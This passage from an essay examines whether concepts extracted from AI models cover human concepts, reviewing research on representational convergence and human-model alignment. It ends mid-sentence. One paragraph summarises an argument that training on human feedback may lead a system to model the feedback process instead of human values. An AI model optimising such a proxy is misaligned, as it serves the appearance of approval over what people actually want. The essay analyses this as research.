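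A test can also make a poor match look good. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares 36 sparse autoencoders with 26 simple human concepts, one for each letter of the alphabet. The autoencoder's counterpart of a letter matched the human concept in only 5 per cent of the 936 cases. In 55 per cent, the counterpart was too broad, something more like "has this letter near the start". It typically included 97 per cent of the right tokens but was 2.7 times as large as the human concept.

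A test could miss this if it uses equal numbers of tokens that do and don't belong to the human concept. Suppose that one token in 25 belongs. A counterpart with those typical figures will be right about 95 per cent of the time on the test, but in ordinary text nearly two thirds of the tokens it picks out will be wrong. The paper reports a similar effect in its own held-out tests, where broad descriptions scored higher than the letter because the balanced sample didn't penalise them for being broad. A test of a list should therefore use cases in the proportions in which they will come up.

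Another way to check a list is to let people answer "none of these". Robotics researchers have tried to make robots detect this for themselves. Their robots start with a fixed list of things a person might care about and learn what the person wants from physical corrections, such as a push on the arm. If a push looks like a mistake whichever of these the person has in mind, the real reason is probably missing from the list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a robot that learns less from such pushes. This greatly reduced what the robot learned by mistake from corrections that were irrelevant to its list, and did no harm when corrections were relevant. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations of a task. In experiments with a robot arm and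 a user study, the method helped the robot recognise input that its list couldn't explain.

The gardener's original list, "dandelion" and "self-sown plant", shows how this could work for labels. If she keeps a self-sown poppy and removes a thistle, she can't mean either concept, because "self-sown plant" includes the poppy and "dandelion" excludes the thistle. Those two answers are enough to show that her concept isn't on the list, provided she made no mistake and somebody thought to ask about a poppy.

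The method's main weakness, according to the 2020 paper, is that a rich list of concepts nearly always contains something that fits, so the robot may mistake a missing concept for a little noise in the person's behaviour. In the extreme case, if the list contains every Boolean function of some features, one entry will fit any consistent set of answers and the method will never detect that a concept is missing. The combination rules that improve the list's coverage therefore also make its gaps harder to detect. The method also can't distinguish an incomplete list from a robot's wrong idea of how people give corrections.

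After "none of these", the person needs a way to add the missing concept. The 2018 paper says that a robot would ideally identify missing features and keep adding them to its list, but it leaves this for later work. It warns that a single correction is very little to learn a new feature from. The gardener can add "poppy" with one word, because the model very likely has that concept already. If the model lacked the concept, she would have to label enough examples to train it from scratch, which is the work the list was meant to save her.

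### Three meanings of "only if"

Whether people can rely on a list "only if" the concept is convergent depends on what relying on it involves. Someone might plan to use one of a hundred models that all fit the same description, such as "predicts English text well", and want to know whether that model has a certain concept.

A guarantee requires all hundred learners to have the concept for a reason that follows from their description. A concept that every learner of a certain kind must acquire is convergent among those learners, so the argument succeeds for guarantees, almost by definition. The translation theorem gives the claim more substance by specifying which concepts all the learners it covers must encode. A narrower description, such as "trained on most of the public web", allows a guarantee for more concepts, but still only those that such training must give a model.

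We need less to justify expecting a model to have the concept, since it is enough that most of the hundred models have it. The argument still applies before anyone has tested the model, because the best reason to expect a concept then is that similar training tends to produce it, which is a form of convergence. But the concept needn't be natural, and learners with different data needn't share it. For example, we can expect a model trained on the web to have the concept "offside", but have no reason to expect it in one trained on telescope images. Test results can replace convergence as the reason if the intended concept resembles the tested ones. A concept of weeds that excludes poppies probably resembles them less than "golden retriever" does.

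The argument fails if the only question is whether the procedure will succeed, because the other ninety-nine models don't affect that. The lawyer whose kind of citation turned up in only one of Paulo and Belrose's two training runs would have found exactly the right concept on the list from that run. Convergence would have given the lawyer a reason to expect this, but the search could succeed without it.

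### When convergence isn't enough

Convergence does not guarantee that a list will work either. One reason is that the model may have a concept that the list lacks. Templeton and colleagues describe their own lists as incomplete, although the longest had room for 34 million features. The London boroughs are about as convergent as a local convention can be, since any model trained on enough English text will learn them. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the longest list.

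Making the list longer is an inefficient remedy. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts generally need a longer list before they get features of their own. About 65 per cent of the features on the longest list also never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with about 2 per cent on a list of one million features.

A convergent concept may also match ours on ordinary cases but differ on unusual ones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* cites experiments by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers, where adding a faint, noise-like pattern is enough to make an ordinary classifier label an apple a toaster with high confidence. This mismatch can appear without an attacker, since a search for the image the classifier scores as most apple-like also leads to pictures that don't look like apples to us.

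Fort and colleagues then trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to agree. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could recognise. For example, a cloud altered to pass as a mountain gained a dark outline, and its white became snow. The ordinary classifiers had therefore converged with people on typical photographs without sharing their concept. Whether this spoils coverage depends on the new cases. A person sorting holiday photographs would never notice the difference, but someone using the classifier's score as a target for an image generator would soon notice it.

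Finally, a model can have the right concept and training can still select a different one. *Alignment By Default* discusses this problem for human values, starting from the fact that labels are only a proxy for what people want. Wentworth put the chance that networks trained to predict the world would contain human values in some simple form at about 70 per cent. Even if they did, he gave only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that further training on human feedback would make a system use that concept. The feedback has to be good enough to point to the values, but too noisy for the system to work out exactly how people produced it. Otherwise, a model of the feedback process fits the data better than the values do. These figures are one researcher's guesses from 2020, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

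The gardener could have the same problem. Suppose she labels a hundred plants at dusk and marks four young poppies as weeds because she mistakes them for thistles. She means "self-sown and not a poppy", which fits 96 of her labels, but "looks like a weed at dusk" fits all hundred, so a method that picks the best fit will choose it. More labels from the same evening would only add evidence for the wrong concept.

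## Do models converge on one another?

Convergence is the best reason to expect an untested model to have a particular concept, so it matters how far real models converge. To measure this, researchers give two models the same items and check whether items that lie close together in one model's representation also lie close together in the other's. They can't compare the representations number by number, because one model may represent a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the tenth number in one has no fixed relation to the tenth in the other.

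### Counting shared neighbours

Most of the debate relies on the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the set of $k$ items that lie nearest to it in model A's representation, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for model B. With $n$ items, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

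Suppose two models process photographs of five plants, and we list each plant's two nearest neighbours.

| Plant | Neighbours in model A | Neighbours in model B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dandelion | thistle, poppy | thistle, oak | 1 |
| Thistle | dandelion, poppy | tulip, poppy | 1 |
| Poppy | tulip, thistle | tulip, thistle | 2 |
| Tulip | poppy, thistle | poppy, thistle | 2 |
| Oak | tulip, poppy | dandelion, thistle | 0 |

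The models share six neighbours out of ten, a score of 0.6, which is only slightly above chance. If model B's neighbours were chosen at random, each of model A's neighbours would have a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among them, so the expected score would also be $k/(n-1)$, which here is 2/4, or 0.5. With 1,024 items and $k = 10$, the chance level is only about 0.01, so a score of 0.1 would be clear evidence of agreement.

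### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this score to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, and the hypothesis is that a model that learns enough from either kind will recover the scene's structure.

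They first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that solved more tasks from a standard collection had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision model processed the images and the language model processed the captions. The score was based on how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

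Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this convergence. First, every additional task rules out some representations, so models that can do many things have fewer to choose from. Wentworth similarly expects general ability to make learners converge. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. Third, networks favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to favour them more strongly, which narrows the choice further. They also note that learners with different senses may never have identical representations, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

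### Shuffling the captions

Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, both of which make larger models look more alike.

The width of a representation, meaning its number of dimensions, can make unrelated models look similar. This mainly affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' complete tables of similarities between items. When a representation has far more dimensions than there are items, unrelated items end up almost at right angles. Each item is then similar only to itself, so the two tables can match even if the models have nothing in common. The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours, $k$, and the number of items, $n$.

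The other is depth. Nobody knows beforehand which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images. They then repeat the entire comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, many times. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that chance alone would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

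$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a chance threshold of 0.20, and a pair of large models scores 0.50 with a chance threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the large models looked more similar only because their chance threshold was higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. It lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. They conclude that the evidence for global convergence, meaning similarity in how models arrange all the items, largely disappears. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours but not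 on how far apart they are.

### Fifteen million items

With only 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbour only because the collection has nothing closer. If it contains just two cars, each will probably be the other's neighbour in both models. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) describe how the models pick different but sensible neighbours when there are more cars to choose from. The vision model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that mentions the same make.

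Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original images as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the score at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 with the original collection to 0.008 with 15 million items. At $k = 1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, meaning that the two models had the same nearest neighbour for about one query in 17 with the original collection and one in a thousand with the largest. In the examples the researchers inspected, most of the matches remaining in the larger collections were near-duplicates, such as two slightly different crops of one picture.

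A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, because the chance level falls even faster than the score as the collection grows. But two identical representations would score 1 at any collection size. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data, such as two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger collection doesn't by itself push the score close to zero.

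Agreement between vision and language models also held steady as the collection grew when Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to one hundredth of $n$. For 15 million items, this means comparing each item's 150,000 nearest neighbors. The models therefore agree on which items are broadly similar, but not on each item's closest neighbors.

The missing detail might be absent from the captions, since a short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Agreement improved with caption length, but stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Measured by how the models ranked the distances between all pairs of photographs, agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between vision models. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences,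 it was 83 to 92 per cent.

They also found that within single ImageNet classes, where the differences between photographs are finer, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent as high as agreement between vision models, compared with 51 to 58 per cent across the whole collection. So models don't simply share coarse distinctions and differ on fine ones.

They also checked whether newer language models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues found. The trend partly continues when ability is measured by tests close to predicting text. When it is measured by tests of science, general knowledge and logic, recent models are no more aligned with vision than older ones. This may be because a model could get better at logic, for example, without learning more about how things look.

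### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that Gröger's team had changed two things at once. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so either change could explain the difference between the two measures' results.

To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the shortest total length. Their score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. Across the same 204 pairs of models, it closely tracked the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally.

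They then added distances to both measures. After putting the two representations on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely its lengths $D_X$ and $D_Y$ in the two models match:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance and is unrelated to the threshold in the shuffling correction. If a link is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and less than 0.0001 at $\tau = 0.01$. At these three settings, the local score retained 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value, and the global score 83, 35 and 6 per cent. The tendency of more capable models to agree more also faded as the tolerance shrank.

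Agreement on distances is therefore much weaker than on relations, whether we compare neighbours or the whole tree. Even so, the figures are roughly what we would see if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10 to 20 per cent. Differences of that size fail at the strictest settings, but they would often be harmless to someone who wants a list of concepts, since a group of similar items can be somewhat more spread out in one model than in another and still be recognisable.

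### Where the three tests disagree

Gröger et al. and Koepke et al. disagree mostly about terminology. Gröger et al. call an item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 "local" structure. Koepke et al. point out that ten out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection, which they consider a broad scale, and they also found stable agreement at that scale. The two teams do disagree about what should count as convergence, because Koepke et al. think a shared representation would have to match in fine detail too.

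In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of all these studies to try to explain the conflicting results. They confirmed that the mutual nearest-neighbour score depends on scale. Each time they doubled the number of images, the score fell by about a third for pairs of a vision and a language model, by about 14 per cent for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for pairs of language models that differed only in their random seed. The score falls partly because adding images at fixed $k$ brings the nearest neighbours closer, so the score measures agreement on finer detail. But the different rates of fall show that some pairs share much more fine detail than others.

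You's team and Gröger's disagree about whether global relations converge. Shi and colleagues found a weakness in the spanning tree. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise swapping that link in would make the tree shorter. In the pairs they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the two trees shared. You's global score is therefore mostly the local score at $k = 1$ in another form. The remaining links, which join separate groups of items, matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they match more often in larger models.

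Shi and colleagues were equally critical of the evidence against global convergence. The shuffling correction removes the similarity that the best-matching pair of layers would show by chance, and for CKA this chance level can grow faster with model size than the uncorrected score. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correction changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. But when they compared a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their own evidence on this point is limited, since two of the families had only three models each.

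More troublingly, the finding that models grow more alike as they grow larger can depend on whether extreme values in their representations are capped before comparison, a step most readers would not notice. Huh and colleagues had capped them. When Shi and colleagues did the same, using the middle layer of each model in the BLOOMZ family, larger language models had neighbours more like those of vision models, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between size and similarity. Without capping, the correlation was −0.92. The claim that models agree well above chance about broad groups is much safer. It also matters more for coverage, which depends on what today's models have in common rather than on the trend.

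### Translation without paired examples

Vision and language models are hard to compare because a photograph and its caption contain different information. Models trained on the same kind of data match more closely. The most striking evidence comes from text-embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate one model's vectors into another's without giving it any passage encoded by both models. They trained it to produce vectors that resembled the second model's, and to recover the original vector after translating it there and back. In the best cases, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the second model's actual vectors for the same text.

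This translation could not work if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways. Its success suggests that a concept found in one text model can often be carried over to another, which helps users whose developer replaces the model every few months. But a cosine similarity of 0.92 leaves an angle of about 23 degrees between the translated vector and the real one, enough to misclassify a borderline case. As with other language models, the two may also be alike because they trained on overlapping text rather than because they both reflect the structure of the world.

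### Molecules and materials

Scientific models are a better test of whether the world itself produces convergence, because many of them learn from physical data instead of human descriptions. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, and others take the 3D position of each atom. The researchers measured similarity with a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are near neighbours in both models, usually with $k = 25$ and 50,000 structures, which is a finer scale than ten neighbours out of 1,024.

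Models that take strings as input and models that take atomic positions were more alike than any pair of vision and language models in the study by Huh and colleagues. Protein sequence models and protein structure models were nearly twice as alike as the most similar string and position models for small molecules. Among models that predict a material's energy, those with smaller errors were more similar to the best one. The models also needed similar numbers of dimensions to describe a given dataset, about five for small molecules near their resting shapes and about ten for a more varied set of materials.

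These results fit the idea of a natural abstraction well, but the models don't always converge. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but was unlike the other good models. Among materials similar to those in the training data, two models with different designs and the same training data were more alike than two with the same design and different data. So even though the models all describe the same physics, much of what they share depends on their training data.

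The models also agreed closely on large molecules unlike anything most of them had seen in training, but nearly all of them performed badly on these molecules. They agreed because nearly all of them produced almost the same representation, which lacked the features needed to tell such molecules apart. A high similarity score can therefore mean that every model lacks the same concept. Pooling lists of concepts from several of these models would not help, because none of the lists would include the missing one.

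Results for models of matter can also depend on the level of detail. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged each model's representation over all the atoms in a structure and found that Orb-v3 and MACE were strongly aligned. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Li and Walsh that compared single atoms in crystals and found almost no overlap between the neighbours in Orb-v3 and those in a group of models including MACE. The two studies used different data and measures, so the level of detail may not fully explain the different results.

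### Galaxies

Galaxies offer another test, since different instruments record the same objects in very different ways. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues compared eleven families of models, ranging from about ten million to ten billion parameters, on images of galaxies and on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. They used simple probes to test whether the models' representations contained a galaxy's redshift (how far the expansion of the universe has stretched its light), the total mass of its stars, and how fast it forms new ones.

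Larger models contained this information in a more usable form. The better a model did on the physics, the more its neighbours matched those of other models, even between images and spectra, which share almost no low-level patterns. Global similarity, measured by CKA, did not track performance. Borrell and colleagues take this as support for the Aristotelian hypothesis over the Platonic one, although the doubts about CKA and about what counts as local apply here too.

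Galaxy models do not seem to have fully converged, since one model can still add information to another. *Gestalt* (Smith and Sourav, 2026) combined the representations of 22 models into one, with no further training beyond a single mathematical compression. The combination outperformed each individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' shapes and physical properties. Adding more models also improved it, as did including more varied designs.

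This could mean that each model knows something the others don't. Or, as Smith and Sourav explain it, the models may all have noisy versions of the same representation, and combining them averages out the noise. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) raises the similar question of whether aligned models carry redundant or complementary information. Either way, someone who wants a good list of concepts has a reason to draw on several different models, even if they look alike by the usual measures.

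### Similar readings, different answers

All these comparisons use representations of an input, such as a photograph or a molecule. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models that represent a question similarly then do similar things with it. They gave 16 models 800 problems that tested mathematics, science, common sense and avoiding popular misconceptions. For each model, they found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be right. They then used CKA to compare the layers before and after that point, mostly for 14 of the models.

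The average similarity between models was 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the later layers. Usama and Chang conclude that models share a way of encoding questions but reason about them differently.

Their other findings are just as hard to reconcile with the Platonic hypothesis. Models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), though mathematics was an exception. Networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). This suggests that part of the similarity between language models comes from their common design and that training can make them less alike.

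These figures are uncorrected CKA scores, and Gröger's team showed how easily such scores rise by chance when a representation has many dimensions and there are only a few hundred items. The score of 0.864 for untrained networks may be largely due to this. Usama and Chang did find the same pattern with nearest neighbours, which are less sensitive to the number of dimensions, and the gap between earlier and later layers is too large to dismiss easily. But calling what they compared "reasoning" overstates it, since they took the representations only from the last token of the question, before the models had written anything. Later layers prepare the next token, and models that split text into different tokens may differ there even if they would solve the problem in the same way.

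Someone making a list of concepts is more likely to find ones that take a similar form across models by looking in the earlier layers for concepts about what a question contains, such as "mentions a percentage". Concepts about what the answer should be are less likely to carry over. Usama and Chang tested one such concept by training a probe to predict when one model's answers would be correct, then applying it to another model. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time.

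### From shared neighbours to shared concepts

None of these measures tests directly for a concept. Suppose two models both encode whether a plant is self-sown, but one also encodes the colour of its flowers in great detail and the other the shape of its leaves. Most plants will have different nearest neighbours in the two models, so the models' score will be low, but a probe could still find "self-sown" in both. The fall to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million items therefore shows that fine concepts are weighted differently in vision and language models, but not that either kind of model lacks the other's concepts.

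A high score can mislead in the opposite direction. Two models may match perfectly in treating young poppies and young thistles as neighbours, but that doesn't show whether either model can distinguish the two, as the gardener does.

Models are much more likely to share broad concepts than narrow ones. Models with different designs, and even models trained on different kinds of data, group the same items into broad regions. If the extraction method works, a concept that covers a whole region, such as "car", "flower" or "galaxy", is likely to be on the list of concepts extracted from any capable model trained on relevant data. A concept that picks out only a few hundred images from 15 million may be on one model's list and not on another's, perhaps depending on the kind of data each was trained on. For someone interested in the pose of a car, a vision model is the better starting point, but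 a language model is probably better for its year of manufacture.

It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to learners in general. The 204 pairs in the tests by Gröger's and You's teams come from only 17 vision models and 12 language models, so they are far from independent. The models also learned from data that people shaped. The language models learned largely from web text. Many of the vision models learned from photographs of things people found worth photographing, and some learned from categories or captions that people supplied. Even the test items are images that people chose for an encyclopedia and then described. Agreement between the models may therefore tell us more about this data than about the world it describes.

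*The Concept of Representation in ML* draws on the philosophy of mind to make a related argument that alignment between models is not enough to support strong conclusions about the structure of reality. The results for galaxies and molecules are stronger evidence about that structure than the others, because physical measurements don't depend on how people describe the world. But they concern only a few properties, and training data still made a large difference to the models of materials. To better test what any capable learner would find, researchers could train models on different tasks, using data with no common source, and check whether particular concepts, not only neighbourhoods, appear in all of them.

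The gardener doesn't need such a strong result if she plans to use only models trained on photographs and text from the web. The evidence about such models gives her good reason to expect "plant" and "flower" on the list from next year's model, but very little reason to expect a concept of weeds that excludes poppies.

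## Do models have the concepts people have?

Models can agree with one another and still disagree with people. *The One-Word Census* (2026) describes a survey in which 105 language models each named one example of a category. For trees, 95 per cent of the models answered "oak", which only 31 per cent of people name first. The models' answers varied far less than people's. Across 14 categories, the most popular answer took 75 per cent of the models' votes but only 34 per cent of people's, and models and people had the same favourite in just five. Still, 92 per cent of the models' votes went to something that at least one person had also named.

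High similarity scores between models could therefore reflect tendencies that models share with each other but not with people. Finding out requires comparing models with people directly. Researchers can't read a person's representation as a list of numbers, so they compare choices, ratings, brain recordings and mistakes.

### The odd one out

Much of the recent evidence comes from a simple task. A person looks at three pictures, say a dog, a fish and a chair, and picks the one that differs most from the other two. For a model, researchers take the representations $x_i$ of the three pictures and compute a similarity for each pair,

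$$S_{ij} = x_i^{\top} x_j .$$

The picture left out of the most similar pair counts as the model's choice. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. People don't always agree with one another, so researchers judge a model against a human ceiling, which measures how well people's choices match other people's. In related tasks, people rate the similarity of two pictures from 0 to 10, or arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together.

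In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected choices from 473 people on three kinds of image triplet. They compared these with the choices of several pretrained vision models, before and after fine-tuning the models on human-like judgements.

| Pictures in the triplet | Pretrained models (% agreement) | After fine-tuning | Human ceiling |
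|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36 to 57 | 66 to 69 | 62 |
| All from one category | 46 to 63 | 59 to 63 | 66 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70 to 94 | up to 93 | 89 |

A model can beat the ceiling because the researchers compared it with the majority's choice, which a single person often misses.

The pretrained models did best when two pictures belonged to the same everyday category, so they clearly group dogs with dogs. They did worst on how different categories relate, where the weakest model barely beat guessing. That model represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds, whereas a person would group lizards with other animals. Everyday categories such as "car" and "flower", which models tend to share with one another, therefore seem to match ours fairly well, but broader ones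 such as "animal" match less reliably.

The models may still contain the information needed for the wider groups. Before any fine-tuning, Muttenthaler and colleagues took SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and looked for a transformation that would make its choices more like people's. They allowed only an affine transformation, which can stretch, rotate and shift a representation but can't add information. Agreement with people on a large set of everyday objects rose from 44 to 62 per cent, against a ceiling of 67. SigLIP's representation already contained most of the information needed to match people's choices, but with the wrong weighting.

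This is encouraging for coverage, since a method that extracts concepts could in principle find "animal" even where the model's own distances obscure it. But finding the right weights took a lot of human data. The set of everyday objects came with 4.7 million choices by more than 12,000 people.

The adjusted SigLIP then labelled ten million triplets of new photographs, and the researchers fine-tuned the other models on these. In 32 of 40 tests, the fine-tuned models were better at learning a category from a single labelled example. Human-like weights may therefore also help with selection, where a person wants to give as few labels as possible.

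### Dimensions that look alike

Two learners can make the same choice for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, tried to identify the reasons. They used the same 4.7 million human choices and simulated 20 million choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier. For each set of choices, they found a small number of dimensions that predicted them, such as "round", "green" or "food-related". They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

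The two sets of similarities had an overall correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions reached correlations of about 0.8, but the correlations fell steadily across the remaining pairs. Most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is or what it is for, while many more of the network's concerned how it looks. The same was true of CLIP, the model from the tank experiment, but to a lesser extent.

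The network had a dimension that looked like "animal". The pictures with the highest values on it showed animals, and the usual tools for interpreting a network's features suggested that its dimensions matched their labels. But when Mahner and colleagues looked for pictures on which it differed from the human "animal" dimension, they found animals with very low values, and cages and wire mesh with high ones. Photographs of animals often include cages, so the mistake resembles that of the classifier that learned to find chest drains.

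This is a concern for anyone who reads a list of extracted concepts, because people usually name a concept from the examples that activate it most strongly, and those are the least likely to show how it differs from the human concept. A person who picked "animal" from the list would learn only later that the concept also responds to cages, unless someone had included an empty cage among the questions.

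### Words and typical examples

Researchers can put the same kind of question to language models in words. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models questions such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. Each model answered 35,000 of these about 128 objects. From the answers, the researchers placed every object in a 30-dimensional space, so that objects the model judged similar lay close together, and compared this with a space built from human choices. If $h_i$ is the human position of object $i$, measured from the average, and $m_i$ is the model's, the score is

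$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - T(m_i) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert^2},$$

where $T$ is the rotation, scaling and shift that brings the two spaces closest together. A score of 1 means that they match perfectly.

The best predictor of a high score was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models also scored higher, but size explained little after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Models trained on images as well as text scored no higher before this adjustment and somewhat lower after it. Instruction tuning may bring a model's concepts closer to ours, or it may only make the model better at answering this kind of question. The method can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses the model's answers, not its internal representations.

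More capable models didn't always arrange the objects in a more human-like way. GPT-5.4, a strong OpenAI model, scored lower than some open models that do much worse on standard tests. FastText, a small and much older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did notably well. These results are some evidence against the idea that learners converge on human concepts as they become more capable, although a test of 128 familiar objects leaves little room for capability to matter.

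Studdiford and colleagues also found that models matched people better on typical members of a category than on unusual ones, and better on concrete things than on words with several meanings. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied typicality more directly, using data from classic 1970s psychology experiments in which people judged how good an example each item was of its category. An orange, for instance, is a very typical fruit, and a squash is an atypical one. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

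Shani and colleagues clustered the items by their representations in more than 40 language models and compared the clusters with the human categories. The match averaged about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 for their best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as high as models a hundred times larger. But for most models, an item's closeness to its category correlated only weakly with people's typicality ratings (below 0.2).

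That last figure comes from the input vectors, before a model processes them, so it may understate what the models contain. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports a fairer test on actions that people rated as typical or untypical of ten moral categories. Even at the best layer of each of 23 models, the correlation averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55.

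Typicality matters for coverage because a classifier often measures how close a case is to the centre of a category and draws a line at some distance. If a model orders the cases differently from people, no choice of distance will put the line in the right place. The models' tendency to name "oak" is compatible with such a difference, because a model can reliably name the most typical tree even if distances in its representation are a poor guide to how typical a palm is.

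### Is compression the reason?

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off. Any set of categories saves effort by treating different things alike, and loses detail for the same reason. They score a set of categories $C$ for items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c \rVert^2 ,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for item $i$, $\bar{e}_c$ is the average vector of its category, and $\beta$ sets how much detail matters. Lower is better. The first term is the number of bits that a category reveals about which item it is. With eight items, putting everything in one category gives 0 bits, two categories of four give 1 bit, and eight separate categories give 3 bits. The second term measures how spread out each category is.

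By this measure, the models' clusters are more efficient than human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep detail that seems wasteful but helps them adapt to new situations.

The conclusion may be right, but the measure favours the models. The researchers formed the clusters with k-means, an algorithm that works by reducing the second term. Human categories developed for other purposes and outside that vector space, so they were always likely to score worse. The weak typicality correlations are better evidence of a difference, and they don't depend on the explanation.

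### Recordings from the brain

Researchers can use brain recordings to compare models with people without depending on what people choose to report. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave vision models the same photographs that people had looked at during brain scans, then fitted a regression to predict the brain activity from each model's representation. In the best-predicted visual areas, the typical model reached about 60 per cent of the highest score that the noise in the recordings allows.

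They also found that models whose representations were closer to those of the best image classifier predicted brain activity better. Convergence among models is some evidence of convergence with people, at least for vision. But a regression can use whichever features help and leave out the rest, so a model can predict brain activity well without organising its concepts as people do.

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found an example of this. They recorded the brain activity of a speaker telling eight stories in Mandarin, and then of 22 people listening to the recording. Another 20 people, and five language models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, emotion and animacy (whether something seems alive).

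The researchers used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, and then used that prediction to predict the listeners' activity. They measured what the word meanings contributed as

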